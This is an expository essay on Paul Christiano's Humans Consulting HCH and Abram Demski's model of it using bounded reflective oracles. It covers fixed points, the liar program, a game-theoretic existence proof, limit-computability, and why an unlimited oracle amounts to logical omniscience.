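# Modelling Humans Consulting HCH with a Bounded Reflective Oracle

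## Humans Consulting HCH and what a formal model of it needs

Humans Consulting HCH (HCH) is an idealised process for answering questions. A person works on a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies in the same way. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), named the process in a January 2016 post, *Humans consulting HCH*. He wanted a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after thinking about a question far more thoroughly than any real person can. Nobody could carry out the full process, but a trained system might approximate it. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, later proposed a mathematical model of HCH in which a human has access to a bounded reflective oracle. Such an oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs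 that consult the oracle themselves, provided the programs stay within set limits.

### Hugh and his machine

Christiano defines HCH by imagining a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question Q exactly as Hugh would answer Q if he had the machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who also has a machine and can consult another copy. The name is recursive too, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" (Christiano credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea of a recursive acronym).

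Each copy has a fixed period in which to work, perhaps an hour, and the machine replies instantly, however many copies contribute to the reply. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research group that studied how to split hard problems into short tasks, explains why. If replies took real time, all the work done by the copies below Hugh would have to fit into his hour, and Hugh would have little reason to ask.

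Suppose Hugh gets a mathematical conjecture that he cannot prove in his hour. He sees that he could prove it using three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks the machine about each. The copy who receives A cannot prove it directly, but notices that it would follow from three simpler statements, Aa, Ab and Ac, and asks about those. The copy who receives Aa finds a short proof, writes it down and stops. The copy working on A combines this proof with the replies on Ab and Ac and writes an answer for Hugh. Some replies may be disproofs, or reports that a copy got nowhere, and whoever asked has to decide what to do with them. Copies on separate branches never communicate, so together they may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

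All these people are copies of Hugh with the same machine. A copy three levels down behaves differently from Hugh only because he has a different question. Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and relays its answer. Each copy does the same, so no copy ever works on the question. The definition also doesn't determine the machine's answer. Whether the machine answered "42" or anything else, Hugh would relay that answer, and the machine would have imitated him perfectly.

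Hugh can avoid this by asking only questions that are smaller than the one he received, by some measure that cannot decrease forever. Every chain of questions then ends with a copy who answers without asking another question. He can also include with each question the list of questions that led to it, so that a copy can notice a loop, such as A depending on B, B on C, and C on A.

### From considered judgment to HCH

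Christiano had described the idea earlier in an essay on the website Arbital, *Implementing our considered judgment*, which didn't use Hugh or the acronym HCH. In its setup, a person receives a question as a computer file of at most one gigabyte and has a few days to write an answer file. They may write programs, run experiments, talk to friends or call a function J, which takes any question file and immediately returns an answer.

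R^J is the function that takes each question to the answer this person reaches with J at hand. Since the person can call J as often as they like, R^J should in some sense be at least as good as J. If J = R^J, then J is a fixed point, meaning that days of further thought with J's help change none of its answers. Christiano says that such a J reflects the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may choose some of its answers at random, but it doesn't guarantee that there is only one. HCH is the equation J = R^J with Hugh's machine in place of J.

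Christiano's clearest example of why a fixed point should give good answers is chess. To decide whether White can win from some position, the person goes through White's moves and, for each, asks J whether White wins from the resulting position. At checkmate they read off the result. If J is right about the later positions, R^J is right about the earlier one, so by induction the person's considered judgment about chess can be perfect, although nobody looks more than a move ahead. Games that can loop need care, because any verdict can be consistent around a cycle of positions. The same method works for a long computation if its memory fits into the gigabyte. The person carries out one step, then asks J for the result of the rest.

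No such proof is available for a question such as how best to get to the moon. The person could split the possible proposals into two groups, ask for the best of each and compare them. They could also ask which method to use or where an argument might go wrong. Christiano was optimistic about this, but gave reasons for doubt in the same essay. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, and the same may be true of adults on harder subjects. He replied that adults know to ask how they should approach a question and have time to absorb the answer. This makes it plausible that adults are past some threshold, but does not prove it.

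Christiano's other worry was about the fixed point itself. If some answer V led anyone who read it to answer their own question with V, a machine that replied V to everything would satisfy the definition. He thought so extreme a case unlikely, since people can answer some questions without help, but he expected unforeseen answers to become more plausible where people search by brute force or their questions depend on each other in circles. If close scrutiny could not catch such answers, he would fall back on sets of questions in which every chain ends.

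By 2016 he was calling HCH the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though the version of the post in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes it as "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on the different ways researchers use the idea, points out that nobody can observe enlightened judgments and check HCH against them, so HCH works as an ideal to aim at. The essay contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, enough time and a knowledge of their own biases. That definition describes only a result, while HCH also describes a procedure for reaching one. This makes HCH a useful target for training methods such as iterated distillation and amplification, in which a system learns to imitate a person who is helped by copies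 of an earlier version of the system.

### A predictor in place of the perfect copy

People can't build the perfect imitation in Hugh's machine, so Christiano also defined versions they could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCH^P is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P, so every level uses a prediction instead of a perfect copy. This differs from P's prediction of HCH, which would be P's best guess at the ideal process's output. Christiano expected HCH^P to predict less well but to be much easier to implement. A trainer can record what a real person writes after consulting the current predictor, but has no record of what HCH would have written.

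The essay on considered judgment describes how such training might work. The builder keeps a log of past questions and answers, and J's answer to a new question is the predictor's guess at the next entry in the log. In 99 per cent of cases, that guess is the output. In the remaining 1 per cent, the person also takes a training question, spends the full few days on it with access to J, and adds the question and their answer to the log. If the predictor predicts perfectly, J gives the answers the person would reach with access to J, so J = R^J.

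The choice of training questions matters a great deal when the predictor is imperfect. Nearly all randomly generated files are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999 per cent of random questions and wrong about every question anybody wants answered. Christiano proposed training the predictor to also predict which questions come up in answering other questions, and drawing the training questions from those predictions.

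One reader of the 2016 post suggested building HCH^P up in levels. Level 0 is P's learned prediction of the unaided human. On the natural reading, level n is P's prediction of the human who can consult level n − 1, and HCH^P is the limit as n grows. Each level needs its own round of training, so in practice we can only approach the limit.

Christiano defined parallel versions for a reinforcement learner, whose output a human scores, and for a prediction market. None of these systems can be more capable than the algorithm or market inside it, and he did not know whether they would be as capable. He also saw a tension between capability and fidelity, because a guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

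### Weak and strong HCH

The process described in the 2016 post is now called weak HCH. Its copies exchange only ordinary questions and answers, each short enough for a person to read in the time available. This rules out some simple tasks, such as sorting a list of a million items, which Ought points out a person could not even read in fifteen minutes.

A pointer, a short reference to a piece of data, removes this obstacle. A copy can pass the pointer on without reading the data, or open it to see a little at a time. A copy asked to summarise a book might see the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest, and send that pointer to another copy with a question.

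Strong HCH, which Christiano introduced in a later post, also has pointers to people. In weak HCH, a copy answers once and can't be questioned further. Strong HCH lets Hugh send a message to a copy labelled @1 and receive a reply together with a new pointer, @2, which stands for that copy as it was after the exchange. He can ask @2 a follow-up question, or ask @1 something else as though the first exchange hadn't happened. He can also include either pointer in a message to somebody else. Many readers take plain "HCH" to mean the weak process, though Christiano came to use it for the strong one. Demski's model has nothing that corresponds to pointers or follow-up messages, so it is best read as a model of weak HCH.

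### Programs that consult an oracle

That model comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It consists of a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the rule for the current state and the symbol under the head determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A Turing machine may eventually stop and leave an answer on the tape, or it may run forever. Its running time is the number of steps it takes before stopping. A time limit usually depends on the length of the input. For example, a machine might be allowed n² steps for a question of n symbols.

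An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can query an outside source of answers, called an oracle, and get each reply in one step, however much computation the answer would otherwise take. The oracle machines in Demski's model can also flip coins, so the same program may give different outputs on different runs.

HCH closely matches a program with an oracle. Hugh is the program, his question-answering machine is the oracle, and his hour is the running time. In the usual theory, however, the oracle's answers are fixed before any program consults it. For example, an oracle might give answers about which ordinary Turing machines eventually stop, and it need not cover programs that use oracles. In HCH, the answers depend on what Hugh would do with those same answers.

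HCH is also hard to model formally because Hugh is a person. *Epistemology of HCH* notes that no one can specify a human formally, and that the words researchers use to describe the human they have in mind, such as "cooperative" or "reasonable", are about as hard to formalise as good judgment itself. Anyone who treats HCH as a model of computation has to replace the human with a program, or with an oracle that has stipulated properties. They can then prove things about what the process can compute.

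### Demski's proposal

Demski made his proposal in the post *Relating HCH and Logical Induction*, as part of a larger comparison between HCH and logical induction, a theory of how beliefs about mathematics and computation should improve with more thinking. He described the post as more or less a combination of ideas from Sam, Tsvi and Scott, giving only their first names, and said he did not know whether any of them would endorse the full analogy.

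In Demski's account, HCH is a computation that starts with a simulated human who can consult a bounded reflective oracle and who asks it only about simulations of themselves with the same access. Conversely, people in HCH can carry out any program that uses such an oracle. Where the program consults the oracle about another program, the person asks another copy to work through that program and report back. Demski therefore treated HCH and computation with a bounded reflective oracle as interchangeable. This claim is about idealised people who follow instructions without error, and it leaves open how well actual people would do.

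A formal model of HCH must first give its self-reference a meaning. Suppose Hugh is asked "Will you answer no to this?", puts the same question to his machine, and gives the opposite answer. He would contradict any machine that always gives the same answer, so no such machine can imitate him. But if the machine answers yes half the time and no half the time, so does Hugh, and the imitation succeeds. Reflective oracles generalise this solution by allowing random answers in such cases.

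The model also needs to limit how much each person can do. Hugh has an hour, and he must hand on, as questions, any work that would take longer. A reflective oracle with no such limit on the programs it answers for would give the result of any computation, so a human who consulted it would be far more powerful than a realistic HCH. Demski's bounded oracle limits the running time of each program, just as Hugh is limited to an hour.

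Limiting each person's time does not limit the number of people. Some versions of HCH give the human a fixed number of questions to divide among the copies below, and Demski's oracle has a corresponding limit on the size of the whole tree of calls. Without such a limit, the Hugh who passes every question on unchanged would stay well within his hour at every level, but the tree beneath him would never end.

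## How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

Christiano connected reflective oracles with people questioning themselves before he gave HCH its name. In *Forum Digest*, jessicata (2015) lists Nisan Stiennon's post writing up the idea. Benja Fallenstein had begun with agents that predict each other through formal logic, and Christiano suggested using programs instead. The forum post *probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria* also credits Christiano with the version of the oracle that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) later defined in *Reflective Oracles*.

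### The two conditions

The oracle answers one kind of question: does program M output 1 with a probability greater than p? The threshold p is a fraction between 0 and 1. M may flip coins and may query the same oracle, but it must stop with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The pair (M, p) is a query, and O(M, p) is the oracle's answer. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions on every query:

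- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

P(M = 1) is the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with this same oracle. If that probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or choose at random with any odds. Its answers to separate calls are independent, even when the calls repeat the same query. The probability that it answers 1 to each query therefore describes the oracle completely.

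Suppose a program M never consults the oracle and outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle must answer 1 to (M, 0.6) and 0 to (M, 0.8), and it may answer (M, 0.7) either way. Another program can use these answers to estimate M's probability by binary search. It tries the threshold 1/2 and gets a 1, so it moves up to 3/4, gets a 0, and moves down to 5/8. Each answer halves the possible range, so ten queries narrow it to a width of 1/1,024.

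An oracle that always gave the same answer to the same query could not meet the two conditions, for the same reason that no such machine can imitate a Hugh who contradicts it. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain a description of itself, so a program can ask the oracle what it will output and then output the opposite of the answer. Whichever answer the oracle gave would be wrong, no matter how much computing power it had.

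Fallenstein and her co-authors find the same difficulty in Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is stable, because the losing player would foresee the loss and switch. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Game theorists usually solve this by letting the players choose at random, and reflective oracles use the same solution.

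### The liar and the self-confirming program

The liar program, M = 1 − O(M, 1/2), outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer to the query (M, 1/2). Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so P(M = 1) = 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, which would make 1 − x = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, which would make 1 − x = 1, also a contradiction. So x = 1/2, and the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the threshold at which the conditions permit a random answer.

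Fallenstein and colleagues say that an oracle can handle the liar by flipping a fair coin. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) adds that every reflective oracle must do this, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the result for agents that learn about one another.

For a liar that uses a different threshold, M = 1 − O(M, p), the same argument gives x = 1 − p, because that puts the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly at the threshold. At p = 0.9, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.1, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.9. The random answer hides very little about the program, since the oracle still answers reliably at other thresholds. For example, the liar with threshold 1/2 is a fair coin, so the oracle always answers 1 to (M, 0.4) and 0 to (M, 0.6). But no program can use the oracle to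 predict the result of a particular run of the liar.

The self-confirming program, M = O(M, 1/2), outputs whatever the oracle answers, so P(M = 1) = x, where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1. If x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so x = 1. If x is less than 1/2, it must answer 0 with certainty, so x = 0. If x is 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and answering 1 with probability 1/2 keeps x at 1/2. The two conditions therefore allow x to be 0, 1/2 or 1 and give no reason to prefer any of these values.

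The self-confirming program is a yes/no version of the Hugh who passes every question to his machine unchanged and relays the reply. Random answers solve the liar's problem, but they don't determine what this program should output.

### Answers that persuade every reader to repeat them

A reader of Christiano's 2016 post, cousin_it, objected that HCH probably has many fixed points and that some might be weird. One example, which Christiano himself had worried about, was an answer V that everyone who reads it repeats. In another, HCH could be irrationally convinced that God exists but also that nobody could communicate the proof. cousin_it also asked how anyone who only approximates HCH would know that the approximation leads to the right fixed point.

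The self-confirming program shows how such a fixed point can arise. A machine that replies V to everything is right about Hugh, just as an oracle that always answers 1 is right about that program. A machine that gives sensible answers may also satisfy the definition, because Hugh has no reason to write V if he never reads it.

Christiano accepted the point and replied that if chains of questions can go on forever, a full specification of the human still leaves a class of possible solutions. If that class contains a bad one, he said, somebody has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

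The two programs support his caution. Suppose a builder approximates the oracle in rounds, each time working out what the program does with the previous round's answers and changing the answers to match. For the self-confirming program, any starting value of x above 1/2 jumps to 1 and stays there, and any value below 1/2 jumps to 0, so the result depends on the starting guess. For the liar, starting at x = 1 gives 0, then 1, then 0 again, and the rounds never settle on the one correct value.

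Whether an answer like V exists for real people depends on human psychology, which the oracle model doesn't cover. The model does show that a program that makes a single call can have several solutions without any brainwashing. Multiple solutions can't arise in this way if every chain of questions must end, which a call budget later ensures.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one oracle meets the conditions for all programs at once, even though each program's behaviour may depend on the oracle's answers about all the others. Their theorem covers programs no matter how long they run, which makes the oracle far too powerful to represent Hugh's machine.

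The proof relies on a fixed point of the following procedure. The procedure starts with guesses for two lists of numbers, the chance that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the chance that each program outputs 1. It then corrects every number using the others.

For a program, the correction handles only the first step and treats the rest as a program in its own right. If the first step is an ordinary one, the program gets the number of the program that remains. If it is a coin flip, the program gets the average of the numbers for the two possible continuations, weighted by the coin's odds. If it is a call to the oracle, the weights are the guessed chances of the oracle's two answers. A program that immediately outputs 1 or 0 and stops gets that output as its number.

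For a query (M, p), the correction compares M's number with p. It sets the oracle's probability of answering 1 to 1 if M's number is above p and to 0 if it is below. If they are equal, any probability from 0 to 1 is acceptable. If the correction can leave both lists unchanged, they describe a reflective oracle.

The proof uses an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem because the oracle's answer jumps from 0 to 1 as M's number passes p. Brouwer's theorem, which gave Christiano his fixed point for considered judgment, requires a rule without jumps, so it does not apply directly. Kakutani's theorem lets a rule give a set of acceptable values instead of a single one, provided that the set has no gaps and that any limit of acceptable values is also acceptable. When M's number equals p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, so the set has no gap. If the oracle had to answer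 0 or 1 with certainty, there would be a gap, and the liar's fixed point at 1/2 would not exist.

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, for any set of queries and any fixed behaviour on all the others, some oracle has that behaviour and meets the two conditions on every query in the set. This lets us extend each solution for the self-confirming program to a complete oracle. We fix x at 0, 1/2 or 1 for the program's one query, and the theorem guarantees suitable values for the rest. The fixed value also satisfies the conditions, so there are at least three reflective oracles that differ on this query and are all correct. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes a reflective oracle as selecting one fixed point that all the players in a game know.

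The proof doesn't show how to find an oracle. Leike and colleagues later gave a procedure that produces better and better approximations to one, though nobody running it can tell how close the current approximation is.

The same proof covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. It behaves as if the program output 1 with some probability q between 0.3 and 0.5, so it answers 1 to thresholds below q and 0 to thresholds above q. Leike and colleagues use a looser definition, under which the oracle may give either answer to any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues return to a single cutoff, so a binary search always converges to the same number. A Hugh who must answer within his hour always stops, so for him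 q is the probability that he says yes.

### The finite case as a game

If the queries are few enough, the existence proof needs only ordinary game theory. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a set of n queries whose programs query the oracle only about members of the set and make at most B calls each. They turn this set into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. The game has a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's choice, which may be random, is a best response to the others' choices. Any equilibrium gives answers that meet the two conditions on all n queries.

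Each query has a main player, whose chance of choosing 1 represents the oracle's chance of answering 1. For the query (M, p), this player earns p for choosing 0. Choosing 1 should earn, on average, P(M = 1), the probability that M outputs 1. The player then does better by choosing 1 if P(M = 1) > p and 0 if P(M = 1) < p. If the two are equal, the player can choose 1 with any probability.

The hard part is making the second payoff depend on the main player's odds rather than on the choice the player has just made. In the liar's case, if the game paid the main player 1 − a for choosing a = 1, that payoff would always be 0, so the player would prefer the certain 1/2 and always choose 0. The liar would then always output 1, and the oracle's answer of 0 would be wrong.

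The remaining players solve this. Every main player has B copy players, and the game's payoffs make each of them choose 1 with the same probability as the main player, but independently. Their choices represent the separate answers that programs get when they call the oracle. Each copy player plays against an auxiliary player. The copy player earns a payoff of 1 if it makes the same choice as the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns a payoff of 1 if it matches the main player and the copy player does not.

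Let x be the main player's chance of choosing 1 and c the copy player's. The auxiliary player earns (1 − x)c on average by choosing 0 and x(1 − c) by choosing 1. If c were greater than x, the auxiliary player would earn more by choosing 0. The copy player would match it by always choosing 0, so c would be 0, which cannot be greater than x. If c were less than x, by the same reasoning c would be 1, which cannot be less than x. So c = x at every equilibrium.

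The liar is one query with one call, so n = 1, B = 1 and the game has three players. The main player earns 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it earns 1 if the copy player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise, which is worth 1 − x on average. In the only equilibrium, each of the three players chooses 1 with probability 1/2. For the self-confirming program, the main player instead earns 1 for choosing 1 if the copy player also chooses 1, and nothing otherwise, which is worth x on average. The main player's probability of choosing 1 at equilibrium can then be 0, 1/2 or 1, as before.

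A program that makes two calls can need more than one copy player. Let M query (M, 1/2) twice and output 1 only if the answers differ. They differ with probability 2x(1 − x) = 2x − 2x², and the x² term requires two independent samples, so the game now has five players. For choosing 1, the main player earns 2 if the first copy player chooses 1, but loses that 2 if both copy players do. The solutions are x = 0, where the answers never differ, and x = 1/2, where they differ half the time.

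This version of the proof is constructive, since any method for finding Nash equilibria also finds the oracle's answers. Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of the game, there is a reflective oracle with which they play it.

### Writing Hugh as an oracle machine

Hugh's machine replies in sentences, while the oracle answers questions about probabilities with 0 or 1. To fit Hugh into the model, we can replace him with a program, Hugh(Q), that simulates his hour of work on the question Q and outputs his answer. We assume for now that every question has a yes/no answer, with 1 for yes. Whenever the simulated Hugh asks his machine a question R, the program must give him the answer 1 with the same probability that Hugh(R) outputs 1.

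Hugh's question R is answered by drawing a threshold p uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and using the oracle's answer to (Hugh(R), p) as the reply. Suppose a copy of Hugh would say yes to R with probability 0.7. The threshold falls below 0.7 with probability 0.7, so Hugh hears yes exactly as often as his copy would say it. With a fixed threshold of 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 every time, so Hugh would always hear the more likely answer.

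A uniformly random number has infinitely many digits, so no program can write it out in full in a query, but Wyeth and colleagues prove that a program can still sample with exactly the right probabilities. A simple method is to draw p one binary digit at a time. The first digit, a coin flip, places p in the upper or lower half of the range. A query at 1/2 shows which half contains the probability of yes. If the halves differ, the program can tell which number is larger and stop. If they are the same, it repeats the step within that half. Each round ends the search with probability 1/2, so the average is two queries. There is no fixed maximum, but stopping after ten rounds and guessing changes the probability of yes by at most 1/1,024.

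With this method, the model reproduces HCH's results for Hugh's two awkward habits. If he always contradicts his machine, his probability q of saying yes must satisfy q = 1 − q, so q = 1/2. If he always relays the reply, the equation is q = q, which every probability from 0 to 1 satisfies. Sampling therefore allows even more solutions than the fixed threshold did in the self-confirming program, which had three.

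A program that simulates an answer of more than one word can't sample the words independently. Suppose Hugh replies to some question with "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half. Each word is yes with probability 1/2, so a program that samples the two words separately will produce "yes, no" or "no, yes" half the time, though Hugh never gives either reply. The program has to sample the first word and then sample the second from the replies that begin with that word. If the first word is yes, the second is always yes.

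The forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* gives the general method. Earlier versions of the theory used an oracle that could answer questions about whole strings of output. The post instead uses a one-bit oracle and considers programs that take all the bits so far as input and output only the next one. The probability of a whole string is then the probability of its first bit, times the probability of its second bit given the first, and so on. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses the same construction for infinite sequences of bits.

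For Hugh, the next-bit program takes a question and the beginning of an answer. If the simulated Hugh composes his whole answer at once, the program can estimate the probability that his answer starts with these bits and the probability that it starts with these bits followed by a 1. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next bit is 1. Binary search finds both as closely as the program needs, though unusual beginnings need finer thresholds because both probabilities are tiny. Once the next-bit program exists, sampling an answer of 1,000 characters at eight bits each takes about 16,000 queries.

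Hugh now hears each possible reply to a question with the same probability that he would give it himself. This is Christiano's equation J = R^J, applied to answers that may be random. Because a reflective oracle exists, the equation has at least one solution for any Hugh that a program can simulate.

If Hugh is limited enough, the finite theorem gives nearly the same result. Suppose he deals with only 100 yes/no questions, asks at most five of them in his hour, and samples each reply in at most ten rounds. Ten rounds of halving can use 1,023 different thresholds, so the 100 questions give 102,300 possible queries. He makes at most 50 calls to the oracle. The game then has 102,300 × 101 players, a little over ten million, and each equilibrium is a consistent set of answers for his machine, apart from a small sampling error.

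## Why an unlimited reflective oracle is too powerful to model a person

Hugh's questions to the oracle have so far been about what a copy of himself would say after an hour's work. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about every other program that stops, however long it runs. Demski argued that this makes it too powerful to stand in for Hugh's machine, because access to it amounts to logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person knows the result of every computation, and every logical consequence of what they know, without having to work any of it out.

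### One query in place of an hour's thought

In HCH, Hugh looked for lemmas that would imply the conjecture he could not prove in his hour, and he asked his machine about each. With an unlimited oracle, he can instead spend the hour writing a program that goes through every string of up to a million symbols and checks whether it is a valid formal proof of the conjecture. This check is mechanical, since each line of a formal proof must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The program outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it doesn't.

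If the formal language has 100 symbols, there are about 10^2,000,000 strings, far more than any physical computer could check. But the list is finite, so the program always stops, and it flips no coins, so it outputs 1 with a probability of either 0 or 1. Hugh can therefore learn the correct verdict from one query with the threshold 1/2. If he also wants to see the proof, he can ask whether any proof begins with a symbol from the first half of the alphabet, then keep halving the remaining symbols until one is left. Each symbol takes up to seven queries, so a proof of 1,000 symbols takes about 7,000, which a short script can make for him.

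Hugh no longer needs to divide the question, judge which lemmas look promising or decide what to do when a copy reports that it made no progress. A Hugh with no talent for mathematics does as well as a brilliant one if both can write a proof checker. The same happens in Christiano's chess example, where the person went through White's moves and asked about each resulting position. With the oracle, they can write a program that plays out every possible game up to some fixed length and ask about it once. The model no longer describes how a person deliberates, even though its answers are still correct.

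Limiting Hugh to an hour does not prevent this, because the limit doesn't apply to the programs he asks the oracle about. A program that runs for a second can use the oracle to predict one that would run for a trillion years. In HCH, by contrast, every copy of Hugh is also limited to an hour.

Some questions would still require thought. For example, it would be harder for Hugh to write a program that recognises the best way to get to the moon than one that recognises a proof. But he could get the result of any simulation he could describe, so even for these questions the oracle would handle most of the work that a realistic HCH has to divide among people.

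### A search that may never stop

The million-symbol limit in Hugh's program matters. Without it, the program would try longer and longer strings until it found a proof. If a proof exists, the program eventually outputs 1, and the oracle must answer 1. If no proof exists, the program runs forever, and the oracle may answer 0 or 1. So if the oracle answers 0, Hugh knows there is no proof, but if it answers 1, there may or may not be one.

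Fallenstein and colleagues state that their oracles are not halting oracles, which would determine whether any ordinary program ever stops. Hugh is therefore not quite logically omniscient. He can find out whether the conjecture has a proof within any length limit he can write down, even one far above a million symbols, but he can't always find out whether it has a proof at all.

### Computing an oracle in the limit

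Leike and colleagues gave a procedure for approximating a reflective oracle, which proves that at least one is limit-computable. This means that, for any query, an ordinary program can keep revising its guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1, and the guesses will approach the true value.

The program works through a numbered list of all queries. At stage k, it considers candidates that assign each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2^k. To test a candidate, it runs the programs in those queries, using the candidate's probabilities to answer their calls. It abandons any run that takes more than k steps or makes a call about a query beyond the first k, and it trims the probabilities slightly to allow for rounding. This gives lower bounds on how often each program outputs 1 and how often it outputs 0. The program rejects any candidate that fails to answer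 1 with certainty when the bound for 1 is above the query's threshold p, or 0 with certainty when the bound for 0 is above 1 − p.

The liar outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If a candidate answers 1 to the liar's query with probability 3/4, the liar outputs 0 about three-quarters of the time. Once k is large enough that the run finishes and the trimming is small, the lower bound on the probability of 0 is above 1/2. The candidate would then have to answer 0 with certainty, which it doesn't, so the program rejects it. In the version of the test that Wyeth and colleagues use, only candidates within 1/2^k of the correct value, 1/2, pass.

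When a candidate passes, the program extends it to the next stage by adding one query and changing each earlier probability by at most 1/2^(k+1). If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different candidate. The search can't fail, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its probabilities gives a candidate that passes at every stage. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the program returns to it only finitely many times, and its choice there eventually stops changing. Leike and colleagues show that the limit of these choices is a reflective oracle. But nobody watching the search can be sure that the program won't go back again.

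This procedure would be no use to Hugh. At stage 10, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible values, which gives about 10^30 candidates. His proof search also needs more than 10^2,000,000 steps. Until k is that large, the test stops the search before it finishes, so it can't reject a candidate that gives Hugh the wrong verdict.

### Why no program can do better

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle to a precision chosen in advance. Suppose a program could compute the oracle's chance of answering 1 to any query to within 1/3. We could then write a program D that computes this chance for the query (D, 1/2) and outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D is not random, so the oracle's chance of answering 1 to this query must be either 0 or 1, and a result within 1/3 is enough to distinguish the two. D therefore always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which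 contradicts the requirement that the oracle be right about D. The liar causes no such contradiction because it gets its answer by calling the oracle, so its output can be as random as the oracle's.

Leike and colleagues use a program like D to prove that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle, whose values are approximated by a sequence of guesses. We could then check whether any guess is later followed by one that differs from it by more than 1/3, because a program that searches for such a guess halts exactly when one exists. The first guess that no later guess differs from by that much is within 1/3 of the true value, so we could build D again. The halting program might give random answers, but the oracle can report with certainty which answer is more likely, so D would still do the same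 thing every time.

This result needs the words "every reflective oracle". Wyeth and colleagues point out that, because an oracle may give any answers about a program that never stops, a suitable choice of oracle can make any given probability distribution computable. So some reflective oracles contain a solution to the halting problem. For example, given a list of different programs that all loop forever, an oracle can answer 1 to queries about the nth of these if the nth ordinary program eventually stops, and 0 if it doesn't. These answers break neither condition, and the existence theorem supplies suitable answers to all other queries. Anyone who knew about this arrangement could use the oracle to find out whether a given ordinary program stops. By the argument about D, this oracle can't be limit-computable. Saying only that Hugh has "a reflective oracle" therefore doesn't specify how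 much he can find out.

The same paper shows that programs with a limit-computable reflective oracle can compute every probability distribution that ordinary programs can estimate to any chosen precision, and some others, but only limit-computable ones. Wyeth and his co-authors leave open whether any of those others are computable with every reflective oracle. If none are, the only extra power that all reflective oracles share for computing distributions is speed. Hugh would get at once what an ordinary computer could work out given enough time, and that is enough for Demski's argument.

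Wyeth and colleagues also extend the 2016 result from outputs of 0 or 1 to any finite alphabet, with symbol probabilities that add up to 1. Such an oracle would let a program sample Hugh's replies one character at a time instead of one bit at a time. The 2016 proof used the looser definition of the oracle, and their proof shows that an oracle with a single cutoff can also be limit-computable.

### Ideal HCH has an endless tree too

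Christiano's original HCH gives each copy a fixed period to work in but doesn't limit the number of copies, so Hugh could use it for the same search. He asks whether the conjecture has a proof of up to a million symbols and includes instructions for the copies. A copy who receives the beginning of a possible proof answers yes if it is a complete proof. If it isn't, and it has fewer than a million symbols, the copy asks about each of the 100 ways of adding one more symbol and answers yes if any reply is yes. Every chain of questions ends after at most a million additions. The tree contains about 10^2,000,000 copies, but the machine replies instantly, so Hugh gets the answer within his hour.

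Weak HCH can't run the search in this form, because nobody could read half a million symbols in an hour. The person in Christiano's earlier essay could, since they receive files of up to a gigabyte and may write programs. In strong HCH, a copy can pass on a pointer to the text and leave the checking to others. With pointers, HCH can carry out any computation that eventually stops.

This is a good objection to Demski's argument if the argument is about ideal HCH. There too, Hugh can replace deliberation with brute force by giving instructions that any careful clerk could follow. As with the oracle, the definition doesn't determine the answers if Hugh removes the limit on proof length and no proof exists. Some chains of questions then never end, so the copies could all answer no, or those along one endless chain could all answer yes.

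It's also debatable whether so much power is a fault in an ideal. A definition of enlightened judgment doesn't have to be something anyone could carry out in practice. But Christiano's worry about unforeseen answers applied especially to brute-force search, so the extra power may make the ideal less trustworthy.

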